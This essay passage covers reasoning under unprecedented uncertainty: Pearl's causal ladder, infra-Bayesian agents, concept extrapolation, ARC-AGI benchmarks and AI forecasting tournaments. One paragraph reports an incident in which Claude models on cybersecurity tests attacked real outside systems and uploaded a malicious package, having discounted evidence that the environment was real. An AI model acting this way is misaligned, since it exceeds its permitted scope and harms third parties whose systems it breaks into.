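Some dangers do not appear in the data. Dietterich imagines a driverless car that must stay 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, and the car records that it kept its distance. To recognise the near miss, the car would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl puts questions like this at the top of a three-level ladder. The first level, association, covers what seeing one thing suggests about another. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if somebody changed something. The third, counterfactuals, covers how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different.

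Associations can mislead about the effects of an intervention. In an invented example, a government has 100 weak banks and 100 sound ones, and gives emergency support mostly to the weak ones.

| | Weak banks that failed | Sound banks that failed | All banks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With support | 40 of 80 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |
| Without support | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

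Banks with support failed almost twice as often, so a model that knows only who got support and who failed will correctly predict more failures among supported banks. But support helped both kinds of bank. To find out what would happen if the government supported every bank, one weights the failure rates by how common each kind of bank is:

P(failure if all get support) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

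If no bank got support, the same calculation gives 40 per cent. Records of a million more banks would not correct the mistake if they didn't show which banks were weak. The calculation also assumes that weakness affected which banks got support and not the other way round, and we can't confirm this from the table.

Causal knowledge therefore helps with events that have no frequencies. No government in the example has ever supported every bank, but people can still give reasonable odds on the result by combining things they have observed.

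Pearl used to argue that machine learning was stuck at the level of association. Language models complicate this argument because their training text includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of what causes what. Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that they can pick up causal information from this text, so the limits he had described for systems that learn from raw observations don't directly apply to them.

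Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to make good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of whatever produces its data. Their proof works out an agent's probabilities from its choices. Suppose an agent bets at even stakes on whether a bank will fail, and always bets well. We tell it that every bank now gets support, but that with chance q a shock will make the bank fail regardless. If p is the failure rate under universal support, the total chance of failure is q + (1 − q)p, and the agent should switch to betting on failure when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.31, then p is (0.5 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 27.5 per cent. With enough such shifts, one can reconstruct the whole causal model.

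The theorem supports Pearl's view that robust agents need causal knowledge, but it weakens the case for special methods, because it holds however engineers build and train the agent. An ordinary network that coped with enough shifts would have learned a causal model. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), extends the idea to agents that pursue goals over many steps, and finds that an agent concerned only with the next step doesn't need to learn how its actions change the world. The 2024 theorem covers only shifts that alter causes already in the model, not shifts that introduce a cause nobody has thought of.

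### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Binmore objected to Bayesian agents because nobody can list the states of a large world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel treated this as a mathematical problem and proposed infra-Bayesianism as their answer in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). The world contains the agent itself and perhaps more complex agents, so the agent can't hold a complete and accurate model of it. The agent's prior therefore leaves out the truth, and no evidence can add it.

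An agent's wrong assumptions sometimes do little harm. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) considers an agent that assumes it is watching independent flips of a biased coin. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the agent settles on a probability of one half, which is a tolerable approximation. But if the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent will have seen 85 heads after 127 flips and will put the chance of another at about two thirds, just before a run of 128 tails. It makes the same kind of mistake at the end of every run, and each mistake takes longer to correct.

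An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just part of the world. For example, "every second digit is 0" doesn't specify the other digits, so it allows every probability distribution in which that pattern holds. The agent judges each plan by the worst distribution allowed. This worst-case rule also explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. One application in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) is a household robot. A single probability distribution describes the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe what the people around it may do.

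Agents that judge actions by their worst case have trouble keeping to their plans when they learn something new. In Kosoy and Appel's example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". One of two payoff rules applies, and the agent doesn't know how likely each one is.

| | Coin shows tails, agent says "tails" | Coin shows heads, agent says "heads" | Coin shows heads, agent says "tails" |
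|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A pays | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule B pays | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Before the flip, saying what the coin shows is worth 1 on average under rule A and 0.25 under rule B. Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 under A and 0.75 under B. The agent plans to say "tails" because the worst case is better, 0.5 rather than 0.25. Then the coin shows heads. If the agent now considers only what it can still win, either word might earn nothing, so it has no reason to stick to the plan. An infra-Bayesian agent also counts what each rule would have contributed had the coin shown tails, which is 0.5 under A and 0.25 under B. With these amounts included, the worst case is again 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0.5 for saying "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

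Most of what researchers have proved concerns regret:

regret = T × V − total reward over T rounds

Here V is the best average reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy proved that, in a class of problems with a linear structure, an agent can keep its regret from growing faster than about the square root of T. Leaving constants aside, the average regret per round is then 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. The agent eventually does about as well as the guarantee, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes within the limits of the hypothesis.

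*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies agents that predict a set of possible outcomes, such as all the places a car could reach, whatever its driver does. Depending on the hypotheses the agent starts with, the number of mistakes it makes in N rounds stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly with the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N. In the last case, the agent never really learns.

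These guarantees are no use if the computation takes too long. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for one special case. It also proves that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method for them and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

The first working infra-Bayesian learner shows both the benefit and the drawback of caution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a repeated choice between two options, one that paid 1 with probability 0.7 and one that paid 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The table gives each agent's median regret, measured here against the best choice for someone who knew which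 world they were in.

| | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with a correct prior | Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds risky | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds risky | 39.6 | 0.4 | not tested |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without knowing how common risky worlds were. But it did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and in mostly safe worlds it lost about a hundred times as much, because it nearly always took the worse option. The wrong prior was also extreme, since it put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent when the true chance was 99 per cent. A Bayesian agent that was unsure, and gave safe and risky worlds equal chances, would also have had good reason to be careful.

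Infra-Bayesianism is thus a serious answer to the problem of missing odds, but it helps much less with unlisted outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak's agent knows from the start which outcomes are possible and what reward each brings. A designer could make the list long enough to include unprecedented events, for example by counting every possible sequence of camera images as an outcome, just as a language model's vocabulary is enough to describe such events. But the designer would still have to specify how good or bad each sequence is, including those that show things nobody has imagined.

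### Concepts that stop fitting

People state values and instructions using concepts that can stop applying clearly when the world changes. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. Before mechanical ventilators, for example, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped too. Ventilators separated these events, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide which of them counted as death, a question that data on earlier deaths could not settle.

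Armstrong's remedy is *concept extrapolation*, extending a concept to a new situation the way people would want. A system might work out several meanings that fit its past experience, detect when they lead to different actions, and then act cautiously or ask. The standard test is a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earn the same rewards. When researchers moved the coin, ordinary agents often ran past it to the end. In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues reported an agent that could go for the moved coin without any new rewards. But the game is an easy case because there are only two plausible goals and both are visible on the screen.

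In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

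In the tests, "target" was supposed to mean an expendable simulated machine, but it had come to include other people's computers. Anyone could have listed the possibility that the connection was real, so this was not an unknown unknown. The models gave that possibility too little weight. An agent that followed the worst-case rule and counted a real connection among the possibilities would probably have held back. It would also have held back in many genuine simulations, where the testers wanted it to break in.

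## The case that general learning and reasoning are enough, and how it has been tested

Optimists think AI needs no special method for unfamiliar situations, because a model with enough general skills can work out an answer on the spot. Some well-known doubters adopted this view in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought early that year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes a similar change of mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, until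 they began solving open mathematical problems.

### How a model could reach a new problem

A model trained on broader text can rely less on stored answers and gains more from learning procedures that work in many fields. Users can also teach it a new rule in the prompt. If they write that in an invented language the plural of "mib" is "mibbo" and the plural of "tal" is "tallo", a good model will give "renno" for "ren", without any change to its parameters. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them try an idea and drop it. These steps can form a new sequence even if each one is familiar. With 1,000 kinds of step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten, so hardly any can have appeared in the training text.

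Errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, a ten-step chain is right about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred-step chain less than 1 per cent. Long reasoning works best where the model can catch its mistakes, for instance by running code.

De Neufville applies the idea to one-off events. He now thinks human forecasters often rely on judgment only because a full analysis would take too long, whereas AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates. Suppose you want the chance that two countries will agree and ratify an unprecedented treaty this year. There are no past cases of that treaty, but there are records of how often governments turn up to talks, how often talks produce a text, and how often parliaments ratify one. If those chances are 80, 50 and 60 per cent, each assuming the previous step succeeded, the answer is

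0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%

This is a good reply to Knight, whose manufacturer had no table of similar factories. But someone still has to judge which past talks resemble these, and the sum leaves out any route to a treaty that the forecaster hasn't thought of.

### Puzzles that no model has seen

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well between their training examples but badly beyond them. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus describes a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers as examples. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so when the network received 1111, it returned 1110. Most people would have realised that the task was to copy the number.

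The AI researcher François Chollet built a test around a similar worry. He judges intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and holds that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if the system has practised a lot. In the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must infer the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on a similar hidden set in December 2024, at great expense.

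ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder rules. People could still solve it without training. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25 per cent, and that three other teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize.

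ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal moves. The player has to act to find out what the objects are, what the moves do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number taken by people new to the game, and 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best verified score was 0.51 per cent in March and 7.78 per cent in July, after which scores rose very quickly.

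| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The other setup also keeps its earlier reasoning. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the second setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, while the first is better for comparing different companies' models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that an earlier model did badly mainly because it kept forgetting what it had done.

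ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that solved these games by writing each one's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the state of play, which is very different from looking up a stored answer. Marcus, who has long wanted AI to manipulate symbols, might take this as partial support for his view, but here a general model came up with the symbols without engineers building them in.

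These results weaken the original claim. Still, only the individual puzzles in ARC-AGI are new. Developers know the format and can practise on similar puzzles, and the designers use only basic ideas and make sure that people can solve every puzzle. Chollet's foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

### New proofs and ordinary research

Mathematics offers some evidence that AI can produce new ideas. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if removing any single link from a network would not cut off part of it, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had these proofs before, so the models can't have copied them. The claim that AI only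 rearranges what people have written down can be kept only by defining "rearranges" so broadly that it covers most of what mathematicians do.

But mathematics has fixed rules. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a computer could in principle list all such strings in order of length and check each one. In that sense mathematics is a small world, though far too large to search in practice. The statement to be proved is specified exactly, and a model can check whether a step is valid without waiting for events. A government facing a new kind of crisis doesn't know which problem it has to solve, and may learn that it reasoned badly only when the plan fails. To argue from mathematics to every other field, Patel has to show that success in mathematics carries over despite these differences.

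Research without a fixed target seems to be harder for AI. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble telling which findings were important, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault is serious in an unprecedented situation, because a system that can't recognise a better answer may stop looking too soon. However, the tasks all come from one organisation, and they measure the quality of finished work more than the ability to handle surprise.

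### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test the first of the two abilities, giving good odds without frequencies. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²]

Each p is a forecast probability, and each o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. Every two weeks the systems receive 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so the answers can't be in their training data. Half the questions come from data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual. The rest come from prediction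 markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. People and models have answered different questions, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty. In autumn 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better.

The gap had more or less closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though this doesn't prove that they are equally good. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41 per cent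 of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was about 0.15.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest with fresh human forecasts. Programmers enter bots, and the organisers pick the ten that do best on questions only bots answer. They combine those ten bots' forecasts and compare them with the combined forecasts of ten professionals on a separate set of questions, 99 of them in spring 2026. The bots can't see what the professionals predicted. One typical question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

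100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
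| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If every question were yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 would mean about 0.3 per cent less. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the smaller gap, so it could easily be due to chance. When professionals and bots competed individually, professionals still took the top four places.

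This is strong evidence against the view that AI can give odds only where it has frequencies. Kay and King could correctly reply that a good average over a hundred questions doesn't justify the probability it gave for any one of them. But the same is true of an adviser's record, and most people would still prefer an adviser with a good record to one without.

A more troubling limit is that tournaments hardly test the probabilities forecasters give to rare disasters. If the true chance of an event is p, forecasting q instead raises (worsens) the expected Brier score by (q − p)². A forecaster who says 0.1 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent therefore adds about 0.00008 on that question, roughly 1/250 of the 2025 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Yet a town that underestimates the chance of a flood tenfold may wrongly decide not to build a wall. Metaculus's logarithmic score penalises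 the mistake more, but mostly when the disaster happens, and it may not happen in a season of about 100 questions.

Competing for a good score may even make AI systems worse at handling surprises. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater and found that language models hedge too much. They would give something certain a probability of only 95 per cent, on the grounds that unexpected things might happen. The team corrected this by pushing forecasts away from 50 per cent. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70 per cent into 84. This helps on ordinary questions, but in a truly new situation it could remove an allowance for the unexpected that the model was right to make. Metaculus also instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Under Gigerenzer's stable-world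 principle, that advice would work poorly when the world changes quickly.

### Borrowed odds

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes some of the main objections to ForecastBench. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its points are easy to check. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison gets less reliable with time, a problem Metaculus's contest doesn't have. In July the institute promised a new human round for the autumn.

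Good Judgment also complains that many of the supposedly harder questions can be answered from databases. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is much closer to calculable risk than to the uncertainty Keynes described.

The objection about market prices is more important. ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets systems see the current market forecast, and GPT-4.5 largely copied it. Its answers correlated with the prices at 0.994 and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries on the market questions and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of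 36% is about right."

Without the market price, ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5, where always answering 50 per cent would score 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it exactly would have earned about 71. The models also had no access to news, which may partly explain the 51.5, since a person who had read nothing for a year would struggle with the same questions.

It is less clear whether better-equipped systems add information that market prices don't already reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) puts their contribution near zero. Alur and colleagues found that their system, which searches the news and combines many separate forecasts, did slightly worse than busy prediction markets, but that averaging its forecasts with the market's beat the market alone. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting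 a founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Sustained profits would be good evidence, but founders are less likely to mention an AI that lost money.

Copying market prices is a sensible way to forecast an election, but in an unfamiliar crisis there may be no market to copy, or the market may be panicking. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures markets swung towards the view that American interest rates would stop rising. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is a single success chosen by the company, not a track record, but a system that relied on market prices would have changed its forecast with them. The Metaculus results are therefore better evidence that AI can form its own odds, though bots there can also look up prices on similar questions elsewhere.

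### Conditions and causes

People making decisions usually want to know what would happen if they did something. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement. A better test was under way.

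Even a perfect answer to a conditional question might mislead, because it captures only correlation, the first level of Pearl's ladder. For example, a weak economy could both help the Democrats win and cause the crash. One remedy is to ask about many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who won. A machine could consider all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no circumstances, which would be too many for a panel of people.

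The answers are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like. Suppose a civilisation survives in 120 of 200 replays with an alliance and in 90 of 200 without it. The alliance raises its chance of survival by 15 percentage points, and the researchers can score a forecaster on how close its estimate came to that figure. This method measures causal forecasting directly, but nothing can happen in Freeciv that its code doesn't allow.

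### The 5 per cent forecast

AI progress itself has been hard to forecast. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at only 5 per cent. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, within months of the forecast.

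It is tempting to conclude that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but a single miss can't prove that. Someone who gives 5 per cent to each of 20 unrelated events, and is exactly right to do so, should expect one of them to happen. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A forecaster whose 5 per cent events never happened would be poorly calibrated. Still, when such an event happens, it is some evidence against the 5 per cent figure. A rival who had said 50 per cent would have given the event ten times the probability, so by Bayes' rule the rival's figure becomes ten times more credible relative to 5 per cent than it was before.

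A pattern of misses would be stronger evidence, and Alexander thinks forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Some experts disagree. The misses aren't independent, because if AI advances faster than people expect, many predictions will be wrong at once. A list of failed forecasts also leaves out the ones that came true. But if the pattern is real, it is what one would expect from forecasters who rely on past rates while the rate is changing, and the AI forecasters seem to have made the same mistake as the human ones.

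### Questions that somebody had to write

The forecasters may have judged the Millennium Problems badly, but they knew what they were forecasting because the Clay Mathematics Institute had published the list in 2000. Metaculus has to define what counts as a yes before anyone can forecast, and Epoch AI's staff knew what good work on their tasks looked like. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to hiding the possibilities, because players have to discover the goal, but its designers already knew the goal. No test like these could have included Kay's smartphone in 1976, because nobody then could have written the question.

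One could try to test the second ability by asking people and models each January to list what might upset a government's plans, then comparing the lists with what happened. Scoring would be awkward because a long list would match more events than a short one, and a vague entry such as "a new technology changes how people communicate" would match the smartphone without having helped anyone prepare for it.
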